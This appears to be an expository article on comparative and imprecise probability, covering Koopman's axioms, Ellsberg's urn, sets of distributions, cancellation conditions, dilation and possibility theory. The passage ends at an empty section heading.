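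Koopman was less satisfied with Subdivision, and the only simplification he found was to require it just for prime values of n. In *Missed Article* (2020), Mc Kiernan reports that the philosopher James Hawthorne keeps most of Koopman's axioms but drops Subdivision as less intuitively compelling than the rest. Mc Kiernan had derived Subdivision from a much simpler and more general principle, together with an axiom equivalent to two axioms in Koopman's later revision.

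### From comparisons to numbers

Koopman obtained numbers by comparing events with a scale. An n-scale is a set of n mutually exclusive propositions u₁ to uₙ that are all equally plausible given that one of them is true. For example, a fair wheel with n equal sectors gives an n-scale, where uᵢ is "the wheel stops in sector i" and the assumption u is "the wheel is spun". Koopman assumed that an n-scale is conceivable for every n.

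By Subdivision, one sector of a fair wheel with n sectors is exactly as plausible as one sector of any other such wheel. Without it, a person could consistently refuse to compare heads on a fair coin with an even number on a fair die. Koopman then proved that v parts of an n-scale compare in plausibility with w parts of an m-scale exactly as v/n compares in size with w/m.

To measure an event, take a wheel with n sectors and find two whole numbers:

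- t(n) is the largest number of sectors that the person considers at most as plausible as the event.
- T(n) is the smallest number of sectors that the person considers at least as plausible as the event.

As n grows, t(n)/n and T(n)/n always approach limits, which Koopman called the lower and upper numerical probabilities. He called an event "appraisable" if the two limits are equal, and the common limit is then its probability.

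Suppose a person considers all 90 balls in the urn equally likely to be drawn and has no opinion about the mixture of black and yellow. The balls then form a 90-scale. Red is 30 of its parts, so it is exactly as plausible as a third of the wheel. Black has no fixed number of parts, but it implies "black or yellow", which is 60 parts, so it is at most as plausible as two thirds of the wheel. Nothing shows that black is at least as plausible as even one sector. "Red or black" is at least as plausible as red and at most as plausible as a certainty. The table shows t(n) and T(n) for three wheels.

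| Sectors on the wheel | red | black | red or black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 and 4 | 0 and 7 | 3 and 10 |
| 100 | 33 and 34 | 0 and 67 | 33 and 100 |
| 1,000 | 333 and 334 | 0 and 667 | 333 and 1,000 |
| limits | 1/3 and 1/3 | 0 and 2/3 | 1/3 and 1 |

Red is appraisable, with probability 1/3, but black is not. As the number of sectors increases, the gap for red stays one sector wide, so it shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the wheel. The gap for black grows in proportion to the number of sectors, so it remains the same fraction of the wheel.

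The axioms do not yield tighter limits for black. Any probability function that fits the facts about the urn and gives black and yellow positive probability produces a complete ranking that satisfies every axiom. In some of these rankings black is less plausible than a single sector out of 1,000, and in others it is more plausible than 666 sectors. A comparison that is false in any of these rankings cannot follow from the axioms and the known facts. So neither "red ≼ black" nor "black ≼ red" follows, and a person may leave the pair unranked.

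Koopman recovered the usual rules for appraisable events, with some restrictions. If a implies b, b implies c, a/c and b/c are appraisable, and b/c has a probability above 0, then a/b is appraisable and its probability is that of a/c divided by that of b/c. Fine points out that the existence of scales does not by itself guarantee this ratio rule. The decomposition axiom supplies the missing step. If a/c is at most as plausible as s sectors and b/c is at least as plausible as t sectors, with s no larger than t, then a/b is at most as plausible as s sectors given that the wheel stops in one of those t.

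Two events can each have a numerical probability while their union has only a range. Suppose we toss a fair coin after the draw and call the result a match if the coin lands heads after a black ball or tails after any other ball. If the colour of the ball doesn't affect the coin, a match is as plausible as heads both when the ball is black and when it isn't. Alternative Presumption and Complement then imply that a match is as plausible as heads when the colour isn't given, so both have probability 1/2. But "heads and a match" occurs only with heads and a black ball, and its range is 0 to 1/3. "Heads or a match" has the range 2/3 to 1. Koopman proved that if two events are appraisable, their union is appraisable exactly when their intersection is.

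Koopman's numbers are also only finitely additive. For example, in a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number, each ticket has probability 0 of winning, but the probability that one of them wins is 1. Koopman accepted such a lottery instead of rejecting it as contradictory, and concluded that adding infinitely many probabilities is legitimate only in special cases.

### Comparisons that the numbers lose

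If one event's upper value is below another's lower value, the person must rank the first event lower, because some number of sectors lies between the two values. One event can also rank below another when their ranges overlap. For example, black has the range 0 to 2/3 and "red or black" has 1/3 to 1, but black must still rank lower because it implies "red or black". By Verification, black given "red or black" is at most as plausible as a certainty. By Reflexivity, "red or black" given a draw is as plausible as itself. By Composition, black is therefore at most as plausible as "red or black". The ranking is strict because if "red or black" were also at most as plausible as black, Decomposition would make black a certainty given "red or black", and by Implication red would be impossible.

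The two values can sometimes show that a pair is unranked. Whenever X ≼ Y, neither of X's values exceeds the corresponding value of Y. Red's lower value is higher than black's, but its upper value is lower, so no consistent ranking with these values can put either above the other. Equal values don't determine whether two events are ranked. If someone else fills a second urn under the same rules, black has the values 0 and 2/3 for each urn, but a person may either consider black from one urn exactly as plausible as black from the other or leave the two unranked.

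Even appraisable events can have the same numerical probability but different ranks. A dart aimed at random has probability 0 of hitting the exact centre of the target, the same as an impossible event, but by Implication and Complement the hit ranks strictly above an impossible event. Koopman concluded that numerical probability gives "but a blurred rendering" of the underlying relations. Pruss (2025), in *The impossibility of generating comparative probabilities from primitive conditional probabilities*, also counts such comparisons as a reason to doubt that ordinary probabilities capture everything about chance. In Fine's terms, the numbers "almost agree" with the ranking, meaning that if X ≼ Y, then X's probability is no larger than Y's, but the converse can fail.

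### What the scales and the ranking depend on

An urn's equally likely draws can serve as a scale, but most events don't divide into equally likely parts. Koopman compared the assumption that n-scales are conceivable to the imaginary experiments of thermodynamics, and Fine notes that it is a stronger form of an assumption Savage made in his theory of choice. The assumption is less artificial than it may seem, because Koopman can compare events under different conditions, such as "rain, given today's clouds" with "sector 1 to 20, given a spin". The wheel therefore need not have anything to do with the rain.

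A person must still regard the wheel as fair, which is itself a set of comparisons. The person must also stop ranking rain above the wheel at an exact point. If t(100) is 20, the person accepts that rain is at least as plausible as 20 sectors but does not accept this for 21. Keynes's walker, who can't say whether rain is likelier than not, is unlikely to have so precise a limit. The theory doesn't require the walker to have a single number for rain, but it does assign two, a lower and an upper probability.

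More fundamentally, the axioms only connect comparisons with other comparisons. No one can use them to prove that a coin has an even chance of heads, just as no one can use Newton's laws to predict where a particle will be without knowing where it started. Keynes used the Principle of Indifference to get such equalities, and it makes black and yellow equally probable. Koopman rejected arguments from "symmetry of ignorance", which he thought led to insurmountable paradoxes. In his theory, a person may judge black and yellow equally plausible, and the two events then form a 2-scale within "black or yellow". By Composition, black is as plausible as half of two thirds of the wheel, which is 1/3. A person who doesn't make this judgement is just as consistent, and keeps the range from 0 to 2/3 for black.

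Frequencies do not remove the need for a first comparison either. Koopman proved that an event has probability w if the proportion of successes in an endless series of trials is known to approach w and if, for every number t, any t trials are as likely to be all successes as any other t trials. The second condition is a set of comparisons, which Fine identifies with de Finetti's notion of exchangeability. An experimenter may try to test it by checking that the differences between trials don't matter, but applying the result to a new trial means assuming that some other differences don't matter.

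Koopman suspected that no general law could supply the first comparison, and that such judgements rest on a basis "as much of the aesthetic as of the logical order". Some later work treats this as acceptable. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, consider experimenters who can justify only judgements of the form "A given B is more likely than C given D", and ask when these experimenters must agree that two pieces of evidence are equivalent.

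## Comparisons on which a whole set of probabilities agrees

Koopman started from comparisons and worked out which numbers fit them. One can also go the other way and derive a ranking from a set of probability distributions. The unanimity rule counts A as at least as plausible as B if every distribution in the set does:

A ≽ B exactly when P(A) ≥ P(B) for every P in the set.

The distributions might be the opinions of a panel, or hypotheses that one person cannot choose between. *Subjective multi-prior probability* (Alon and Lehrer 2012) gives the example of a committee of experts who have too little data to say whether the smartphone or the tablet market will grow faster. Under the unanimity rule, the committee ranks two events only if all its members can accept the ranking.

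### The urn ranked in five ways

The urn has eight events, which make 28 pairs. In 19 of these pairs one event contains the other, so no distribution gives the larger event a lower probability. The unanimity rule ranks only one of the remaining nine pairs. It puts red below "black or yellow" because their probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3 whatever the mixture. The other eight pairs are unranked. For example, "red or yellow" is more probable than black if the urn holds 20 black balls, but less probable if it holds 50.

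Each distribution alone gives a transitive ranking, and adding the same event to both sides of a comparison never changes the ranking if that event is disjoint from both. The comparisons on which all the distributions agree therefore have these properties too, but they need not cover every pair. Two events tie only if they have the same probability under every distribution, and no two of the urn's eight events do. Here, then, the degree of belief in an event is a function of the unknown p, rather than a number or an interval. It is the constant 1/3 for red, p for black and 2/3 − p for yellow. One function ranks at least as high as another if it is at least as large for every possible p, which makes a set of distributions an example of what the computer scientists Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern call a plausibility measure.

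There are at least four other ways to rank events using the same set. One event can rank at least as high as another when its lower probability is at least as high, when its upper probability is, when both are, or when its lower probability is at least as high as the other's upper probability. The table shows which event ranks higher.

| Pair | Unanimity | Lower | Upper | Both | Lower against upper |
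|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red; black | unranked | red | black | unranked | unranked |
| black; yellow | unranked | tie | tie | tie | unranked |
| red or yellow; black or yellow | unranked | black or yellow | red or yellow | unranked | unranked |
| black; red or yellow | unranked | red or yellow | red or yellow | red or yellow | unranked |
| black; red or black | red or black | red or black | red or black | red or black | unranked |
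| red; black or yellow | black or yellow | black or yellow | black or yellow | black or yellow | black or yellow |

Comparing events by their lower probabilities ranks every pair of events and reproduces the popular choices in Ellsberg's bets, while comparing upper probabilities produces the opposite choices. Neither method reverses a comparison that the unanimity rule makes, but either may turn a strict comparison into a tie. For example, the unanimity rule ranks black above the empty event, but the two have the same lower probability. Like the popular choices, both methods violate additivity.

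Alon and Lehrer describe how a person might arrive at the ranking by lower probability when there are enough events of known probability. The person accepts every unanimous comparison, and ranks an event of known probability above any event that is not unanimously at least as plausible as it. Black is not unanimously at least as plausible as red, so red ranks above black. "Red or yellow" is not unanimously at least as plausible as "black or yellow", so "black or yellow" ranks above "red or yellow".

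Holliday's (2021) slides *Logics of Imprecise Comparative Probability* use a version of the urn with 100 marbles, 30 red and 70 blue or yellow. Someone who treats blue and yellow alike gives each a probability of 0.35, which makes blue more likely than red. People still typically prefer to bet on red, so in this version a single choice is enough to conflict with the symmetrical probabilities. The unanimity rule leaves red and blue unranked, so it is consistent with either bet but doesn't explain the preference for red.

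Requiring both values to be at least as high gives a wrong answer in the fourth row, where it puts "red or yellow" above black, although black is likelier if the urn holds 50 black balls. The rule fails because it compares values from different mixtures. Black is least probable when there are no black balls, and "red or yellow" is least probable when there are 60 black balls. Halpern (2014), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, also starts from a set with one distribution for each possible mixture, but reasons about the interval that the set gives each event.

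Comparing one event's lower probability with the other's upper probability never ranks a pair that the unanimity rule leaves unranked, but it misses obvious comparisons. It doesn't rank "red or black" above black, and it doesn't even count black as at least as plausible as itself.

### Two meanings of "more plausible"

*Logics of Imprecise Comparative Probability* (Ding, Holliday and Icard, 2021) distinguishes two senses in which a set of distributions can agree that A is more plausible than B. A weakly dominates B if no distribution gives A a lower probability than B and at least one gives it a higher probability. A strictly dominates B if every distribution gives it a higher probability. "Red or black" is at least as probable as red under every distribution, but the two are equally probable if the urn holds no black balls, so "red or black" weakly dominates red but does not strictly dominate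 it.

With a single distribution the two relations coincide and can both be defined from "at least as plausible as", but with a set only weak dominance can. Konek describes a person who has learned that Y implies X but has no idea whether X also implies Y. They accept that X is at least as plausible as Y and don't accept the reverse, yet they don't judge X strictly more plausible. Konek concludes that a state of belief should consist of two relations, one for "at least as plausible" and one for "more plausible".

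### Five states that no probabilities fit

Every set of distributions produces a ranking, but not every reasonable-looking ranking comes from a set of distributions. For a single distribution, the natural conditions are the axioms that de Finetti proposed, which Konek lists as follows:

1. The certain event ranks strictly above the empty event.
2. Every event ranks at least as high as the empty event.
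3. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
4. For any two events, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
5. If Z has no state in common with X or Y, then X ≽ Y exactly when "X or Z" ≽ "Y or Z".

De Finetti conjectured that every ranking of finitely many events that satisfies these axioms matches some probability function. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted this in 1959 with a ranking of the 32 events on five states.

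One can build a ranking of this kind by giving states 1 to 5 the weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 and ranking events by total weight. This ranking satisfies all five axioms, but some events tie. Apart from states that both sides share, the ties are:

- {4} and {1, 3}, which both weigh 6
- {2, 3} and {1, 4}, which both weigh 7
- {1, 5} and {3, 4}, which both weigh 11
- {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5}, which both weigh 12

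Now break every tie by putting the event on the left below the event on the right, and do the same where both sides contain additional shared states. The new ranking still satisfies the axioms. Transitivity holds because no three events have the same weight, and additivity holds because shared states play no part in breaking the ties. A probability function that matched the new ranking would have to satisfy

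P(4) < P(1) + P(3)
P(2) + P(3) < P(1) + P(4)
P(1) + P(5) < P(3) + P(4)
P(1) + P(3) + P(4) < P(2) + P(5)

The left-hand sides add up to 2P(1) + P(2) + 2P(3) + 2P(4) + P(5), and so do the right-hand sides. The four inequalities therefore imply that this number is smaller than itself.

A set of distributions can't reproduce this ranking under the unanimity rule either. If every distribution in the set gave each event on the right at least as much probability as the event on the left, the equal totals would force the two events in each of the four pairs to be equally probable under every distribution. The unanimity rule would then produce four ties, but the ranking has no ties.

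A person with these beliefs can lose money for certain. Suppose someone holds four bets, on {4}, {2, 3}, {1, 5} and {1, 3, 4}, each of which pays $1 if it wins. The person thinks {1, 3} more plausible than {4}, so pays a cent to swap the bet on {4} for one on {1, 3}. After three similar swaps, the bets are on {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {3, 4} and {2, 5}. Both before and after the swaps, two bets win in states 1, 3 and 4, and one wins in states 2 and 5, so the person is four cents worse off in every state.

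Ding and colleagues cite a general result that Icard proved in 2016. Suppose people will pay something to swap a bet for one they think likelier to win, and nothing to swap between bets they think equally likely. They can be forced into a sure loss of this kind exactly when no set of distributions fits their comparisons. The result gives a reason to want beliefs that fit a set of distributions, but not to require that they fit a single one. It applies only to people who are willing to trade on their comparisons, which Koopman's theory, for example, does not assume.

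### Cancellation conditions

The philosopher and logician Dana Scott stated in 1964 a condition that rules out rankings like the one on five states. Take two lists of events, A₁ to Aₙ and B₁ to Bₙ, such that every state belongs to as many events in one list as in the other. Scott's condition, known as finite cancellation, is:

If Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, then Bₙ ≽ Aₙ.

Alon and Lehrer compare the two lists to the credit and debit columns of a ledger. Every state contributes the same amount wherever it appears, so the two columns have the same total. If the credit entry is at least as large as the debit entry on every line but the last, then the debit entry on the last line must be at least as large as the credit entry.

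Two of de Finetti's axioms are special cases of this condition. Transitivity (if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z) follows from the lists X, Y, Z and Y, Z, X. Additivity (if X ≽ Y, then "X or Z" ≽ "Y or Z", where Z has no state in common with X or Y) follows from the lists X, "Y or Z" and Y, "X or Z". The five-state ranking violates the condition for the lists {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {3, 4}, {2, 5} and {4}, {2, 3}, {1, 5}, {1, 3, 4}. Each of the first three events in the first list ranks at least as high as its counterpart in the second, so {1, 3, 4} should rank at least as high as {2, 5}, but it ranks lower.

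Finite cancellation has to cover lists of every length. With seven states, some complete rankings satisfy it for all lists of up to six pairs but match no probability function. But if a ranking of finitely many events is complete, ranks every event at least as high as the empty event, doesn't rank the empty event as high as the certain one, and satisfies finite cancellation for lists of every length, then some probability function matches it.

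The proof treats each comparison as a linear inequality in the unknown probabilities of the states. By a standard theorem, such a system has no solution only if some of the inequalities, multiplied by positive numbers, add up to a contradiction. Because the inequalities have whole-number coefficients, the multipliers can be whole numbers too, and multiplying an inequality by three means listing its events three times. Any contradiction would therefore give a pair of balanced lists, which finite cancellation rules out.

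### What changes when some pairs are unranked

Without completeness, Scott's condition is too weak. Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard, in *Inferring Probability Comparisons*, give an example with six states, which one can think of as six horses, a to f, of which exactly one will win a race. Suppose someone judges that

- "d or e" ≽ "a or b"
- "e or f" ≽ "b or c"
- "d or f" ≽ "a or c"

Adding the corresponding inequalities gives 2P(d) + 2P(e) + 2P(f) ≥ 2P(a) + 2P(b) + 2P(c). Dividing by two shows that "d, e or f" is at least as probable as "a, b or c" under every distribution that fits the judgements. A ranking derived from the unanimity rule must therefore include this comparison.

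Finite cancellation doesn't require a person to rank "d, e or f" against "a, b or c". It only lets the person add up whole comparisons and add extra horses to the more plausible side, and getting exactly that ranking would take half of each of the three judgements. So a person can accept the three judgements and everything that follows from them by adding whole comparisons, leave the two trios unranked, and still satisfy finite cancellation.

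This gap cannot occur in a complete ranking. If "d, e or f" were not at least as plausible as "a, b or c", completeness would put "a, b or c" strictly above it. Adding this judgement to the other three gives balanced lists whose last pair is again the two trios. Finite cancellation then implies that "d, e or f" is at least as plausible as "a, b or c", which contradicts the strict ranking.

The remedy is to let the last pair appear any number of times. In generalized finite cancellation, the lists consist of A₁ to Aₙ₋₁ followed by k copies of Aₙ, and B₁ to Bₙ₋₁ followed by k copies of Bₙ. If the lists balance and Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, then Bₙ ≽ Aₙ. For the horses, k is 2. David Ríos Insua proved in 1992 that a ranking of finitely many events comes from a set of distributions exactly when it meets this condition and three simple ones:

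- every event is at least as plausible as itself
- every event is at least as plausible as the empty event
- the empty event is not at least as plausible as the certain event

Alon and Lehrer also proved the theorem and extended it to infinitely many states. The extension assumes, roughly, that one can divide events into parts too small to affect a given comparison, which is similar to one of Savage's assumptions. Without this assumption, the set may only almost agree with the ranking, in Fine's sense, because the distributions may also agree on comparisons that the ranking leaves out.

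Earlier authors had suggested, without proof, that the generalized condition was stronger than Scott's. Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard (2016) proved that it is, for both finite and infinite state spaces, in *A note on cancellation axioms for comparative probability*. So deleting completeness from the standard axioms is not enough to give a theory of incomplete belief. Completeness also helped keep the other comparisons consistent, so a theory without it needs a stronger cancellation condition.

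### Working out what a few comparisons imply

Real people accept only a few comparisons, and the unanimity rule can then tell them which others follow. Take all the distributions that fit the comparisons accepted so far, and add every comparison on which these distributions agree. Harrison-Trainor and colleagues show that three kinds of step are enough to find the additions, and they explain them with a balance scale:

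1. If A weighs at least as much as B, and C at least as much as D, then A and C together weigh at least as much as B and D together.
2. If A and C together weigh at least as much as B and C together, then A weighs at least as much as B.
3. If several copies of A weigh at least as much as the same number of copies of B, then A weighs at least as much as B.

The inference about the horses uses the first step and then the third.

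If the starting comparisons are all between single states, there is a simpler test. "E is at least as plausible as F" follows exactly when one can pair the states in F with distinct states in E that are at least as plausible. Harrison-Trainor and colleagues imagine someone driving to an airport to meet a friend. The driver thinks the friend is more likely to have flown with United than Delta, Delta than Southwest, and American than Frontier. A terminal serving United and American is then a better guess than one serving Southwest and Frontier, because United pairs with Southwest and American with Frontier.

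The driver's opinions don't settle whether to choose the terminal for United and American or the one for Delta, Southwest and Frontier. The second terminal has three airlines and the first has two, so the three can't each be paired with a different airline from the first. If the probabilities are 40% for United, 30% for Delta, 20% for Southwest, 7% for American and 3% for Frontier, the second terminal is the better guess, by 53% to 47%, but other probabilities that fit the driver's opinions favour the first. An older rule in linguistics and artificial intelligence allowed the same state to serve as a partner more than once. Under that rule, Delta and Southwest would both be paired with United, and the driver would go to the first terminal.

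A partial ranking may also fit no distribution, in which case there is nothing to extend. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) examines this problem for a partial ranking generated by a theory of how people should revise their beliefs. Finite cancellation is central to determining whether some probability function fits that ranking.

### Logics of comparison

One can add "at least as likely as" to propositional logic, alongside "not" and "and", and look for axioms from which to prove the sentences that are true whatever the states and probabilities are. For single distributions, these axioms include completeness and Scott's condition. Shiri Alon and Aviad Heifetz proved in 2014 that if one drops completeness and replaces Scott's condition with the generalized one, the provable sentences are exactly those that hold for all sets of distributions.

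Ding and colleagues added a separate symbol for strict dominance, which cannot be defined from "at least as likely as" when there are several distributions. They also added "possibly", where a sentence is possible if at least one distribution gives it a probability above 0. "Possibly, hail is more likely than lightning" is then true if hail is more likely under at least one distribution. Red and black are incomparable in the urn, but "possibly, red and black are incomparable" is false, because the comparison is evaluated at one distribution at a time and each distribution ranks the two colors.

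Checking whether a list of such sentences is consistent is NP-complete, as it is for complete rankings, so allowing unranked pairs doesn't make reasoning about unconditional comparisons fundamentally harder.

*Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2021) obtains the logic for sets of probabilities from a semantics that does not use numbers. Without the axiom of choice, one cannot prove that any two infinite sets are comparable in size. *The Logic of Cardinality Comparison Without the Axiom of Choice* (2022) shows that a logic for comparing sizes without that axiom is also complete for sets of probabilities.

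### What a ranking leaves out

Different sets of distributions can give the same ranking. Suppose a second person learns that the urn holds either 10 black balls or 50. For this person the probability of black is either 1/9 or 5/9, while for the first person it can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Yet the unanimity rule gives both people the same ranking of the eight events. Each pair that the first person leaves unranked is also unranked for the second, because one event is more probable if there are 10 black balls and the other is more probable if there are 50.

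Strict dominance distinguishes these two people because only the second is sure that the urn holds at least one black ball. It does not distinguish the second from a third person who knows that the urn holds either 12 black balls or 48.

The ranking of the eight events doesn't determine that a third of the balls are red. Apart from comparisons between an event and one that contains it, the only comparison is that red is at most as plausible as "black or yellow". This holds whenever the probability of red is at most 1/2, so the set of all such distributions gives the same ranking. Comparisons with a wheel, as in Koopman's theory, restore the lost information. With a wheel of 90 equal sectors, red is exactly as plausible as 30 sectors, and for the second person black is at most as plausible as 50.

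Even with a wheel, the unanimity rule gives the same ranking for "either 10 or 50 black balls" as for "anything between 10 and 50". If two distributions both give A at least as much probability as B, so does every weighted average of the two. Adding these averages to a set therefore never changes the ranking.

Alon and Lehrer respond to this ambiguity by choosing the largest set, which always exists because the union of sets that give the same ranking also gives that ranking. They consider it the natural representation of the person's belief because it leaves out no distribution that fits. There need not be a smallest set. Their example is an endless series of coin tosses. In one set of distributions, any finite number of the coins may have a 1/3 chance of heads and the rest are fair. In another, any finite number may be fair and the rest have a 1/3 chance of heads. The two sets have no distribution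 in common, but they give the same ranking because every event in the example depends on only finitely many tosses.

Even a complete ranking of events doesn't always determine a single probability. Someone who thinks heads at least as likely as tails, and not the reverse, has ranked every event on a single toss. Together, all the probabilities of heads from 1/2 to 1 give exactly this ranking.

### Dilation

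A person who holds a set of distributions can update on new information by discarding any distribution that gave it probability 0 and conditioning each of the others on it. If the new information is a comparison, the person discards the distributions that disagree with it. For example, if someone learns that the urn holds more black balls than yellow ones, only values of p above 1/3 remain, and black now ranks above red.

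Information can also remove comparisons. Suppose someone draws a ball from the urn and then tosses a fair coin, both out of the person's sight. As in the example from Koopman's theory, the result is a match if the coin lands heads after a black ball or tails after any other. The person then learns only whether there was a match, that is, whether "heads if and only if black" is true.

Heads has probability 1/2 under every distribution, and so does a match. The probability of heads and a match is the probability of heads and a black ball, which is p/2. The probability of heads given a match is therefore p/2 divided by 1/2, or p. By the same calculation, the probability of heads given no match is 1 − p.

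| Black balls in the urn | Heads, before | Heads, given a match | Heads, given no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 45 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 60 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| unknown | 1/2 | 0 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1 |

Before the announcement, heads and tails are equally probable. After it, they are incomparable whatever was announced, because some distributions now favour heads and others favour tails. This widening of an event's range of probabilities, whatever is observed, is called dilation.

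The person's ignorance about the urn now extends to the coin. If the urn holds fewer than 45 black balls, a match is evidence for tails, and if it holds more, a match is evidence for heads. The person does not know which way the evidence points. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993) that a closed set that includes all its averages can dilate in this way only if it contains a distribution under which the event and the observation are independent. Here that is the distribution with 45 black balls.

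If the person had known that there were at most 40, a match would have put the probability of heads between 0 and 4/9, and no match would have put it between 5/9 and 1. Either announcement would then have settled which of heads and tails was more probable.

Dilation also occurs in the Three Prisoners puzzle, which Ding and colleagues use as an example. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and each is equally likely to be spared. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names b. If a is to be spared, the jailer could name either b or c, and names b with probability q. After hearing the answer, a's chance of being spared is q/(1 + q). If the jailer has no preference, q is 1/2 and the chance stays at 1/3. If a knows nothing about the jailer's habits, q can be anything from 0 to 1, and the chance goes from exactly 1/3 to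 a range from 0 to 1/2. The range would be the same if the jailer had named c.

### White's objection

The philosopher Roger White argued in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) that dilation counts against sets of probabilities. He imagines that you have no idea whether some claim is true, but an acquaintance knows. The acquaintance writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side, and paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true.

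If your belief in the claim covered the whole range from 0 to 1, it still does after the toss, and your belief in heads now has that range too. White finds this absurd. You know the coin is fair, and seeing a side you can't identify seems to give you no evidence about whether it landed heads or whether the claim is true. If neither belief should change, and the two must now be equal, then your belief in the claim must have been exactly 1/2 from the start.

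You can also predict this change, which is odd. You know before the toss that your belief in heads will spread from 0 to 1 whichever side lands up. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, that a person's present beliefs should agree with the beliefs they expect to have after learning more. If you are certain that in a minute you will have no definite opinion about heads, it is hard to see why you should have one now.

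Part of the reply is that even someone with exact probabilities can reasonably change their beliefs about a fair coin after the toss. Suppose a person treats black and yellow alike in the urn and so gives black a probability of 1/3. If they learn that there was a match, they lower the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3. The coin's fairness settles the probability of heads only while the person has no evidence about how it landed, and the announcement of a match is such evidence.

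An announcement of this kind is irrelevant to heads only if the other event has a probability of exactly 1/2. So White's premise that seeing the painted side tells you nothing about heads already assumes that the claim has probability 1/2. White can defend this assumption by arguing that someone with no evidence either way should believe the claim to degree 1/2. But that is the Principle of Indifference, which Keynes accepted with restrictions and Koopman rejected, and anyone who rejects it has no reason to accept the premise. The example shows how much follows from rejecting the principle, but it is more a clash of intuitions than an independent argument for the principle.

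The philosopher James Joyce answered the point about predictability in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). Your range for heads ends up the same whichever side lands up, but your state of belief differs. If the claim lands up, the coin landed heads exactly if the claim is true. If the negation lands up, it landed heads exactly if the claim is false. A distribution that gives the claim 0.9 therefore gives heads 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. For each distribution in the set, the expected later probability of heads is still 1/2, so each satisfies reflection. Only the range, which leaves out these connections, changes predictably.

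One can also try to prevent dilation. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the "Problem" of Dilation* (2014), consider changing the rule for updating and excluding sets that can dilate. Excluding those sets would be drastic. In the urn example, the announcement dilates heads whenever the possible probabilities of black include values on both sides of 1/2, so a person who knows nothing about the mixture could not hold the set of probabilities that matches what the urn might contain.

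Dilation may still affect bets. Suppose a bet costs 45 cents and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Before the announcement, its expected profit is 5 cents under every distribution. After a match, some distributions give an expected loss of up to 45 cents, and after no match, some give an expected loss of about 12 cents. Someone who accepts only bets that are profitable under every distribution would take this one before the announcement and refuse it afterwards, whatever was announced. They would therefore have a reason to avoid free information, though one could blame the rule for choosing bets, not the set of probabilities.

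## Degrees of belief taken from a lattice

One can choose degrees of belief directly from a lattice instead of deriving them from a set of probability distributions. The lattice's lowest element, 0, stands for "impossible" and its highest, 1, for "fully possible". Each event gets an element, and the degree of "A or B" is the join of the degrees of A and B. The elements need not be numbers, and if some of them are incomparable, events can be too. The idea comes from possibility theory, which uses numbers but doesn't add them.

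### Possibility as a number

A possibility distribution gives each state a number from 0 to 1. According to IEEE's *Possibility theory*, 1 means that the state is fully consistent with the available information and 0 that the information rules it out. At least one state must have a 1, because something must be the case. The possibility of an event is the largest number among its states, so

Π(A or B) = the larger of Π(A) and Π(B).

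The mathematician Niel Shilkret had already studied measures that take the largest value instead of a sum when Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, proposed them as a theory of uncertainty in 1978. *Representation of maxitive measures* (2014) describes them as an analogue of ordinary additive measures.

Suppose someone is on the way to a meeting on the fifth floor and judges four states as follows:

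| | Lift working | Lift broken |
|---|---|---|
| Train on time | 1 | 0.3 |
| Train late | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The possibility of a late train is 0.5 and that of a broken lift is 0.3. The possibility that at least one happens is also 0.5.

Each event also has a necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of its complement. "The train is on time" has possibility 1 and necessity 0.5, while "the train is late" has possibility 0.5 and necessity 0. Someone who knows nothing assigns possibility 1 to every state. Every event except the empty event and the certain event then has possibility 1 and necessity 0, which no single probability function can express.

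Taking the larger of two numbers uses only their order. We could replace 0.3 and 0.5 by "barely possible" and "quite possible" and get the same ranking of events. So some degrees can be incomparable, as long as every two have a join.

### Replacing the numbers

A fuzzy set is one to which things belong to a degree, such as the set of tall people. Zadeh had used numbers from 0 to 1 for the degrees, and in 1967 Joseph Goguen replaced them with elements of a complete lattice, which is a lattice in which infinite collections of elements also have joins and meets. These L-fuzzy sets concern vague membership, not belief. In 1987 Gabriele Greco studied measures of events with values in a complete lattice. An L-fuzzy measure of this general kind gives the empty event 0 and the certain event 1, and gives every event a degree at least as high as that of any event it contains, but it has no rule for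 calculating the degree of a union from the degrees of its parts.

Gert de Cooman's three-part work *Possibility Theory* (1997) defines the degree of a union as the join of the degrees of its parts, even if there are infinitely many parts. It also defines conditioning and independence.

The four-element lattice {0, a, b, 1}, in which a and b are incomparable, can represent the opinions of two weather services. Suppose they agree that snow or hail will fall tonight, but not both. The first considers only snow possible, and the second only hail. If a means "possible according to the first service alone" and b means "possible according to the second alone", then snow has degree a and hail has degree b. "Snow or hail" has their join, 1, which is correct because both services consider it possible.

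Here the union of the two events has a higher degree than either event, whereas with numbers it always has the degree of one of them. So no single state needs the degree 1. For example, neither snow nor hail is fully possible, even though one of them must fall.

The same reading works for any number of sources. Let an event's degree be the set of sources that consider it possible, and rank one set above another if it contains the other. A source considers "A or B" possible exactly when it considers A possible or B possible, so the degree of "A or B" is the union of the two degrees. The degree of "A and B" is at most their meet, the intersection, and may be smaller, because both services might consider rain possible and sunshine possible but not both at once. Sets have the advantage that one can tell what a degree means, though *Several Results on Set-Valued Possibilistic Distributions* concedes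 that returning to them after so many more abstract lattices may look like a step backward.

### The urn, valued by its compositions

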